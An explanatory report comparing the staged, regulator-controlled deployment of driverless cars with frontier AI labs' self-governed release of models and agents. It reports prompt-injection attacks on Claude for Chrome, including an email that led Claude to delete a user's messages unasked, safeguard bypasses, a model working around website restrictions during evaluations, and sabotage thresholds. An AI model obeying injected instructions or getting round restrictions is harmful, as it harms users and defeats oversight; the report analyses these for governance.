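| UN rules of June 2026 | Authority audits the company and assesses its evidence | Monitoring and reporting by the manufacturer | Approval authority acts on the results |

In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, and states regulate who may operate them on their roads. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and can sell them without prior approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which may check compliance later. Companies must also report certain crashes involving automated driving. If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order a recall, which for a driverless car often means a software update.

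Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, tests the limits of self-certification. Tesla told NHTSA that the cars complied with every applicable standard, then began commercial service with a small number of them in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. The agency estimates in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) that about 1,000 vehicles are affected, and says it will examine the process and data behind the certification. A central question is how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards did not apply to the Cybercab.

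That question matters because many of the standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer could argue that a rule about how the driver works the brakes doesn't apply to a car without a driver. It could also apply for an exemption, but exemptions limit the number of vehicles and let the agency attach conditions. If a company can decide for itself that a rule doesn't apply, it has little reason to apply for an exemption. The inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found a violation, and Tesla may be right about the law. Tesla's cars are carrying passengers while the inquiry continues, as is normal under self-certification.

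The result also matters in California, which requires vehicles in driverless testing to meet the federal standards or hold an exemption. If Tesla's certification failed, the Cybercab would need an exemption to get a driverless testing permit there.

Self-certification is fast and cheap, and it lets companies sell a new technology without waiting for officials to understand it. It works best when a standard sets a measurable result, such as a stopping distance, but no federal standard yet does this for how well a driving system recognises a road closure. Waymo's roadworks problem went through both the federal and state systems within six months. The federal recall process produced an update and a report. When the cars continued to enter roadworks, only the state could take them off the freeway while Waymo looked for a better fix.

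Britain begins by defining self-driving in law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act, a vehicle passes the *self-driving test* if it has a feature that its makers intend to drive it without anyone monitoring the car or the road, and that can do so safely and legally. The government judges this for particular places and circumstances. To count as safe, the feature must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, which is a stricter standard than matching the average driver.

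Because the test covers performance as well as intent, a feature that its makers designed for Level 4 and that drives badly simply fails.

A company answers for how each authorised vehicle drives. It must keep sharing information, and it commits a crime if it withholds safety information or gives safety information that is false. If similar rules had applied in San Francisco, Cruise could have faced more serious consequences for its disputed meetings with officials. Inspectors can investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, as air accident investigators do. Driverless taxi and bus services can get their own permits, which in some cases need the consent of local licensing authorities. This gives British cities a say that San Francisco did not have. The Act also changes who is liable for a crash. Most of the Act depends on detailed regulations, and the government has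 been aiming to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

The United Nations rules, which the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted in June 2026, put more weight on the manufacturer. An authority audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, which is its procedures for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the remedy worked. The manufacturer presents structured evidence in a safety case, and the authority tests the claims in it. Once the vehicles are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report what it finds.

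Auditing the company makes sense when a product's software changes every few weeks. Officials cannot re-examine every version, but they can check whether the company would notice if a new one was worse. However, good procedures are easier to document than to follow. An auditor who saw only that Uber had cameras in its test cars might have been satisfied, even though supervisors rarely looked at the footage. Monitoring after approval can catch such failures, but only if the company reports honestly and the authority reads the reports.

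### What the SAE level decides

None of these authorities decides whether a car may drive itself in public by its SAE level alone. The British test does not mention levels, and a federal certificate of compliance does not depend on them. Waymo's cars were Level 4 before California banned them from freeways and still are, and Cruise's cars also kept their level. In both cases the regulator acted on what the vehicles had done and where, which the SAE level does not record.

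California's DMV uses a vehicle's automation level to decide who needs a permit. Its rules cover vehicles that are capable of Level 3, 4 or 5, or that their makers are designing to reach one of those levels, whether or not a test driver is present. They don't cover Level 2 cars, so they require no test miles, safety case or monthly reports from their makers.

This makes coverage depend heavily on a label that the manufacturer chooses. The 2026 rules therefore allow the DMV to look beyond that label and use demonstrations of the technology, reports from other regulators and media coverage when it decides whether a vehicle is covered. If a company tells California that its car is Level 2 but tells investors that the car drives itself, the DMV can consider both statements.

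## How frontier AI labs stage the release of models and agents

Frontier labs mostly decide for themselves when a model or agent moves to its next stage of release, whereas in California the DMV makes that decision for driverless taxi services. The labs test their models for dangerous abilities and strengthen the safeguards when a model reaches a *capability threshold*. They also open a model or agent to a small group of users first and to more people later.

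METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published safety policies that use thresholds, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia. The policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind matter most because these companies build the strongest public models.

### Levels borrowed from biology laboratories

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, graded models by *AI Safety Levels*, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Students can grow harmless bacteria on an open bench at biosafety level 1, while researchers studying the Ebola virus at level 4 wear sealed suits with their own air supply. The required containment increases with the danger of the organism. Unlike driving-automation levels, biosafety levels don't measure how much of the work a person does.

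The labs likewise set their thresholds by hazard, whereas SAE defines its driving levels by the human's role. The model behind the invoice agent would need the same safeguards whether the clerk approved every payment or none. Those safeguards, which might stop the model from explaining how to make nerve gas, would not prevent it from paying the wrong supplier.

Anthropic's current policy has a partial exception, a threshold for AI systems that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage because people rely on them heavily and they have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could push a model over this threshold by giving it more access, without making it more capable.

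### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It has four thresholds:

- *Known weapons*: a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage.
- *New weapons*: a model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon of this kind.
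- *Sabotage*: a model has enough access and independence to make a later global catastrophe much more likely, whether or not anyone intended this.
- *Automated research*: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation.

Anthropic defines doubling as making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so a doubled year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Under the July revision, the threshold does not apply if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress slow down. Anthropic admits that it has found this threshold hard to define.

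At the known-weapons threshold, Anthropic runs *classifiers*, separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, and pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also guards against theft of the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. For automated research, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and for misconduct by staff or models.

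Anthropic's experts gather evidence on each threshold, such as tests of ability and studies of how a model behaves, but the company does not fix the tests in advance. The experts present their conclusions in a *Risk Report* every three to six months. Deciding whether a report makes a good enough case takes judgement, whereas a taxi company can tell whether it has met California's crude 50,000-mile rule.

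The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member, make that judgement and decide whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees appoint some of the directors. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already create, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

An outside review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that an outside researcher would need. The trust can also request one. The reviewers may publish their disagreements, but the policy does not let them stop a release.

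Anthropic's rules for internal use are mainly about disclosure. Its Risk Reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If the company decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The policy does not require it to stop using the model in the meantime.

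### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, *High* and *Critical*. A model at *High* could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at *Critical* could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

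OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, and a board committee oversees them.

In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it could no longer confidently rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to expert assessments and to internal tests from the previous few days. The tests had not established that Astra had these capabilities.

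Anthropic had faced the same problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without having determined that the model needed them. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its log of policy updates that by February 2026 it was also finding it hard to rule out that a new model could fully automate entry-level AI research. This was a threshold in its policy at the time, lower than the current one for automated research. Ruling it out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Treating a model as dangerous when in doubt is sensible, but it leaves the company a lot of discretion over when a doubt is serious enough to count.

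Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a severe risk without extra safeguards. The hazards include weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research combined with the risk that a model works against its developers. The company runs early-warning tests to detect a dangerous ability before a model reaches a critical level. It then explicitly determines whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). It reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, and in September 2025 it extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses.

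| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| What it tests for | Help with weapons, sabotage, automated research | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | Help with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research and misalignment |
| What a threshold triggers | Stronger safeguards and security, with a published risk analysis | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | A safety case, stronger security and limits on deployment |
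| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal group | Internal governance bodies |
| Internal use | Reports on the riskiest internal models | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safety case for some large-scale uses |

### How the commitments changed

Anthropic originally made a stronger commitment. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company pledged to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

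The first major revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024, replaced prespecified tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests could miss new risks or go out of date. The revision also extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six. At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest tests three days late and that some of them had not used basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model.

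Anthropic missed the deadline by only three days, a trivial delay, and deserves credit for disclosing it. But Anthropic itself also judged that the lapse posed minimal risk and then lengthened the deadline, which a taxi company that reported late to the DMV could not do.

In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer had to protect a model's weights from sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that someone making a weapon would more probably get unrestricted help by tricking the public version of a model than by stealing the model. That may well be right, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

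The February 2026 rewrite dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

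Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk better than Anthropic has. Neither condition holds in a close race with a careless competitor, when a delay would be hardest to accept and possibly most useful. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases, and an April revision made clear that it remains free to do so.

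The argument about competitors is stronger for AI than for cars. If Waymo keeps its taxis off freeways, people working there are safer from Waymo's cars whatever other companies do. But the public gains little if Anthropic withholds a model that could help someone build a weapon and another lab releases one just as useful for that purpose. The argument is much weaker for risks inside a lab, such as a model sabotaging its successor's training, because a company's own caution directly reduces those risks.

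OpenAI made a similar reservation when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. It may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks and a stronger standard for reducing them. One analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agrees that the new structure is clearer and welcomes its attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it finds that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

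OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, as Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported, saying that it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that this might justify extra help from the rest of society but did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. He noted that the old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Five months later, Google DeepMind made the opposite choice and added harmful manipulation to its framework. Neither company needed approval from an outside body.

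Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has revised it three times. In April 2026 it added *tracked capability levels* in some areas, alongside its critical capability levels. An independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers this an improvement but calls the new section on governance thin and objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) had already partly conceded this point when it revised the framework in February 2025, writing that choosing the right thresholds and safeguards would require input from governments and wider society.

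### Anthropic reaches its research threshold

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met its automated-research threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's filing with the US financial regulator, in which Anthropic based this finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress.

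Zinner is right that both statements can be true, since one is about a model and the other about a trend. But the difference affects which rules apply. Anthropic's rule on outside review, for example, applies to reports that cover a *model* past the threshold, so the company could have met the threshold by its own account and still have no model that requires the review. A similar gap could not arise in California, where a change of SAE level requires a new application.

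Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) put the delay at six weeks and reported that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work. The company's shares rose on the news, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), which also noted growing criticism of Anthropic from AI safety advocates.

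A six-week delay is modest but still sets a company back in a close race, though the share price suggests that investors did not expect it to do much damage. Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic chose when its own pause began and will decide whether it has done enough to end it. Waymo, by contrast, has to convince the DMV before its driverless cars can return to Californian freeways.

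### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI staged access to a model years before any lab had a threshold policy. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. It released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, spam and impersonations.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, and the largest had 1.5 billion. Between releases, OpenAI and outside researchers studied how people might misuse the model and how to detect its output. By November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

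Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and GPT-2's writing looks harmless now. The months between releases still gave researchers time to study the smaller versions. But in August 2019 two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, so OpenAI had less control over the timing than it seemed to.

Each release was also permanent, because OpenAI published the model's weights and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. Today the leading labs usually keep their best models on their own servers, so they can limit, change or withdraw access later, much as a regulator can order a taxi fleet off the road.

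### Previews of browser agents

Labs have also staged the release of agents that operate a computer. In October 2024, Anthropic offered developers a test version of a feature that let Claude look at screenshots and control the mouse and keyboard. In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser, at first only to American subscribers on its $200-a-month plan. Operator handed control back to the user to enter passwords and asked for confirmation before steps such as placing an order.

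Anthropic's pilot of Claude for Chrome is a good example of a staged release because the company published attack success rates. The agent works inside the user's browser, where it can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. In August 2025, Anthropic opened the pilot to 1,000 subscribers on its most expensive individual plan and put others on a waiting list.

Before the pilot, Anthropic had run 123 tests covering 29 kinds of attack, most of them based on instructions hidden in web pages or emails. Without special safeguards, 23.6 per cent of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. New safeguards reduced the rate to 11.2 per cent.

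An agent is unsafe for general use if one attack in nine succeeds against it, so Anthropic also restricted the pilot. It blocked financial websites, let users grant access one site at a time, and had Claude ask before making a purchase, publishing something or sharing personal data. These limits work like an operational design domain, and they would have ruled out the invoice agent's job.

Anthropic opened the agent to everyone on the same plan in November 2025 and to all paying subscribers in December. By then it had a new model and better safeguards, and it reported an attack success rate of about 1 per cent for a persistent automated attacker. The earlier rate came from a different test, so the two are not directly comparable, but the improvement was probably large. Anthropic acknowledged that 1 per cent was still a meaningful risk.

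Much like a driverless testing permit, the pilot had a small first group, a restricted domain and published results. Anthropic wanted to bring the attack rate much closer to zero before it widened access, but it never named a rate that would have stopped the expansion. No outside body had to agree that 1 per cent was low enough for millions of browsers with access to people's email and shopping accounts.

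Capability thresholds and access sometimes affect the same product. In July 2025 OpenAI combined Operator with its research tools as ChatGPT Agent. As a precaution, it treated the agent as having High capability in biology and added safeguards against biological misuse, although the most obvious risk for an ordinary user was a mistaken purchase.

### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Claude Mythos in April 2026 only to selected partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, according to ITPro. It had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release. Less than three months later, it launched a public version, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Fable passed requests it detected as high-risk to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

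Anthropic has kept this division. On 9 November 2026 it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its launch announcement. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

The two products have the same capabilities but different permissions. A security team defending a hospital's network may need to find and test the same software flaws an attacker would look for, and a model that refuses all such requests is little use to it. Driving permits have no close equivalent to this difference in access, because they depend on the vehicle and the road, not the passenger. A pharmacy is a closer comparison, since it sells some drugs to anyone and others only with a prescription.

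The arrangement works only if Anthropic chooses its Mythos customers well and outsiders cannot get around Fable's safeguards. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They found no method that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but Anthropic suspects that no model can resist every attack.

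### Two steps back in 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic received a US government export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

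The government did not explain its security concern in detail in its letter. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique was used to find a few minor, known software flaws, and it said that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, names GPT-5.5 as one such model. Anthropic was defending its own product, but because the government had not published a finding, outsiders had little evidence to check Anthropic's account against.

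Access returned in stages. Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", in the words of a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

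This was the closest a frontier model has come to the kind of suspension the DMV imposes on self-driving cars. The government stopped a product, restored it first for a small group and attached conditions. But the DMV acts under published rules that give the company a hearing and a way to recover its permit, whereas export controls are designed to keep technology from foreign countries and people. Anthropic's American customers lost access only because the company could not separate them from other users quickly enough.

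In October, Anthropic itself suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after it found that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. Like Waymo's freeway ban, the suspension removed one operating condition and let the rest of the work continue. It did not apply to the products Anthropic's customers use.

Internal tests need strict rules because evaluators often give a model difficult goals and switch off some of its safeguards. But with live web access suspended in testing, a model will first use the live web after its release to customers, so Anthropic has to make its simulated web realistic enough to show the same problems.

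### What the labs' stages lack

| | Driverless taxi in California | Model or agent from a frontier lab |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Testing with a driver, driverless testing, deployment, paid rides | Internal use, selected partners or a small pilot, general release |
| Conditions | Roads, speeds, hours and weather | Blocked websites, vetted customers, screened requests |
| Evidence | Required miles and a safety case, which the DMV reviews | Tests that the lab chooses, some of them by outsiders |
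| Monitoring | Regular reports to the DMV | The lab's own logs, with some results published |
| Who permits the next step | DMV, then CPUC | The lab |
| Who can order a step back | DMV or CPUC | The lab, and sometimes a government |

The labs have copied most of the staged process used for driving automation, except that no independent body decides whether a model is ready for release. The company makes that decision itself, and it also earns money from releasing the model. Cruise had the same incentive, but California's regulator could suspend Cruise's permits when it no longer trusted what the company told it.

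Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted that companies should not have the final say on the rules for AI. In a June 2026 report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must determine the rules. Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. He also wants *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some, and the White House has backed similar steps across the industry.

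An embedded evaluator at Cruise could have watched the full crash video without waiting for the company to share it. But an evaluator who finds a serious problem still needs someone with the power to act on it.

### Laws that supply part of a permit

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about serious safety incidents. They must also send that office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, which customers don't see. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. According to Lawfare, both laws apply to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue.

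California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary framework more like a rule, although the developer still writes it and can revise it.

A lab's enforceable promises may also differ from its well-known ones. Anthropic handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how it meets Californian and European requirements, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. The compliance document is the place to start for finding out what a lab has to do, as opposed to what it intends to do.

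The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Companies that have signed the accompanying code of practice also give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each such model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, test a model itself and fine its developer. It can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can therefore revoke a release under a law designed for AI, but developers still do not need its approval before releasing a model.

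American federal practice is less settled. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers after a request from the government, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the resulting environment as ad hoc. An informal request can delay a release as effectively as a permit requirement, but the company has no published standard to meet and the public has no record of why officials approved the release.

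These laws also apply mainly to a model's developer, whereas an agent's risk depends heavily on what its user connects it to. The EU does regulate some uses directly, such as hiring and credit decisions, but not paying suppliers, and it has postponed the rules for those uses until December 2027. The company with the invoice agent could raise its payment ceiling from £5,000 to £50,000 and remove the clerk without outside permission.

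## How companies exploited level labels and performance reports

California requires a company testing a car at Level 3 or above to get a permit and report to the state, but requires neither from the maker of a Level 2 car. Carmakers there therefore had something to gain by describing their cars as less autonomous than they were. The company with the invoice agent gains nothing by doing this, because it has no official to persuade.

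### Uber's refusal to get a permit

In December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco, without a testing permit, in cars that it advertised as self-driving. California law does not define a car as autonomous if its systems cannot drive "without the active control or monitoring of a human operator". Uber argued that the law did not apply because a person in each car was monitoring it constantly. According to DW, Anthony Levandowski, the Uber vice president in charge of the technology, compared the cars to Teslas, whose drivers could also take control.

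The DMV threatened legal action within hours of the launch, but Uber refused again two days later, as Fortune's *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat* (2016) reported. The permit cost $150, and Alphabet and Tesla already had one, according to ITPro's *Uber's self-driving trial hits red light in San Francisco*, so the fee was unlikely to have been the obstacle. Uber may have cared more that permit holders had to report their crashes and disengagements, which the DMV published.

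A week after the launch, the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars because they were not marked as test vehicles. Uber took them off the road, which KQED called a rare retreat for the company. The DMV had stopped the tests in California without having to prove in court that the cars were autonomous. Uber moved its tests to Arizona, which required no permit, and the fatal crash in Tempe happened 15 months later. Nobody can know whether California's rules would have prevented that crash, since they also relied on an attentive test driver.

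Uber's argument was flawed because California had written rules specifically for testing automated cars with a driver on board. If a supervising driver meant that a car was not autonomous, those rules would not have applied to any car.

### Tesla's city-driving feature

In October 2020 Tesla began giving selected customers a test version of software that drives on city streets, part of a package called Full Self-Driving (FSD). That November, Tesla wrote to the DMV that the feature "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and did not make the car autonomous under the state's definition, according to Muscle Cars and Trucks. In a second letter, in December, Tesla said the final public release would also be Level 2.

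Tesla has real grounds for classifying its software as Level 2, because drivers had to supervise it constantly and Tesla warned them that it might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". But J3016 classifies features by design intent, and SAE International calls it incorrect to classify a feature designed for Level 4 as Level 2 "simply because on-road testing requires a test driver".

In *Do Tesla FSD Beta Releases Violate Public Road Testing Regulations?* (JURIST, 2021), Koopman and the law professor William Widen applied this wording to Tesla's website. Tesla described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If the person does nothing, the system must perform both the whole driving task and the fallback. Tesla expected this to work in "almost all circumstances", which implies a limited operational design domain. Widen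 and Koopman concluded that Tesla had described a Level 4 feature and that its customers were acting as test drivers. Even if Tesla still expected the driver to perform the fallback, the feature would be Level 3 and California's rules would apply.

They also argued that Tesla's letters never clearly classified the test version as Level 2. This is their weakest point, because Tesla did tell the DMV that the feature left the car non-autonomous. Tesla's better defense is that SAE assigns levels to features, and a manufacturer decides where one feature ends and another begins. Tesla could say that supervised city driving was a finished Level 2 product and that unsupervised driving would be a different one.

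That reply would be more convincing if Tesla had sold the two separately, but it sold customers a single package and promised software updates until the car could drive itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, justified the public test by saying that Tesla's own staff could not try every hardware configuration in all conditions. Koopman and Widen seem to have the stronger case based on SAE's wording.

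California law is less clear. *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"* (Smith, 2021) distinguishes a system's *functional level*, what its developer assumes it can do now, from its *aspirational level*, what the developer hopes it will eventually do. Smith agrees with Tesla that FSD was functionally Level 2, but considers it an automated driving system by aspiration. The state's definition refers to capability, and Smith proposes that an unfinished system may already be capable of driving unmonitored, though not yet safely. He also notes that the DMV's regulations cited an older edition of J3016, which lacked the sentence about test drivers.

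The critics disagreed about how the rules applied. Smith thought Tesla's customers could count as test drivers "designated by the manufacturer", so Tesla should follow the testing rules. Widen and Koopman replied in effect that a designated driver has to operate the manufacturer's car, not their own, which would make the release an unlicensed deployment. The DMV enforced neither reading. Tesla held a testing permit throughout, but for several years after 2019 it reported no automated test miles in California, while thousands of its customers used the software there.

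### A ride service at Level 2

Tesla also runs a ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area with drivers who supervise FSD. In a CPUC proceeding, Waymo proposed that companies using Level 2 cars for paid rides file the quarterly reports that the commission requires for automated cars with a driver. Tesla (2025) objected that this would confuse two technologies, produce data of little value and discourage companies from using a feature that improves safety. In February 2026 Tesla (2026) repeated that Level 2 cars should stay outside the commission's programmes, while describing its service in Austin, Texas, as autonomous.

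The CPUC confirmed in March that Tesla's Californian service did not have to report under the regulator's autonomous vehicle programme, according to EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Waymo and Zoox do have to report where each trip took place, how far their cars drove and when a car was stuck for more than two minutes.

Uber, which had once insisted that its self-driving cars were not autonomous, asked the CPUC to stop companies from marketing Level 2 cars as autonomous. Tesla answered on 17 November 2025 that existing law was enough, because the DMV could already act against misleading advertising. Three days later, a judge in the DMV's case against Tesla proposed suspending Tesla's licences for misleading advertising. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed ruling from September, covers matters such as airports and operating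 domains but not either company's proposal about Level 2.

### Names that promise more than the level

In the advertising case, the DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to the "no action required" sentence that Koopman and Widen had analysed. Tesla's lawyers argued in 2024 that the company had repeatedly told drivers to supervise the car. They also said that "capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future updates, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

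Tesla's second argument helped it answer the advertising charge but weakened its position on classification. An SAE level depends on design intent, and if the name described what the product was meant to become, it was evidence of that intent. Otherwise, the name seemed misleading.

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days each. The California DMV accepted her findings in December but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided any suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective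 Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

Tesla then sued to overturn the finding. heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV had no evidence that any customer was confused, and that nobody could buy or use the features without seeing the warnings. Warnings matter, but customers usually see the name first, and the word "full" doesn't fit a product that always needs a driver.

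California reached its decision more than four years after Tesla began using the disputed wording, in May 2021 or earlier, and did not impose a suspension. Customers have also had difficulty getting their money back. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Californian buyers could not sue as a group, because they could not show that all of them had seen Tesla's claim about its hardware. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that the judges did not decide whether the claim was false.

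Germany got Tesla to offer a new name much faster. Its transport ministry called "Full Self-Driving Supervised" misleading, and in September 2026 Tesla offered to call the product "Tesla Assisted Driving". *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) describes this as part of a deal in which Germany supports approval of the system across the EU. Tesla needed that support, whereas in California it was already selling the product. Its American website still uses the old name.

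The "Level 2+" label, which SAE rejects, is a milder case. There is little evidence about whether buyers misunderstand it, and regulators have mostly left it alone.

Since 2023, California law has barred carmakers from giving a Level 2 feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. But the law does not settle which level a feature has. In the Tesla case, the DMV found that the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles. That finding supported the charge of false advertising, but it was also consistent with Tesla's claim that it needed no permit for them.

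### Disengagements and easy miles

Companies with testing permits also had some discretion over what they reported. Until the 2026 rules, California required them to report a disengagement if the technology failed or if the driver had to take over for safety, so each company had to decide which takeovers had been necessary. In its first report, Google listed 341 disengagements over about 424,000 miles, and explained that its cars left automated mode many thousands of times a year for routine reasons. Google applied the rule sensibly, but another company could have judged the same takeovers differently.

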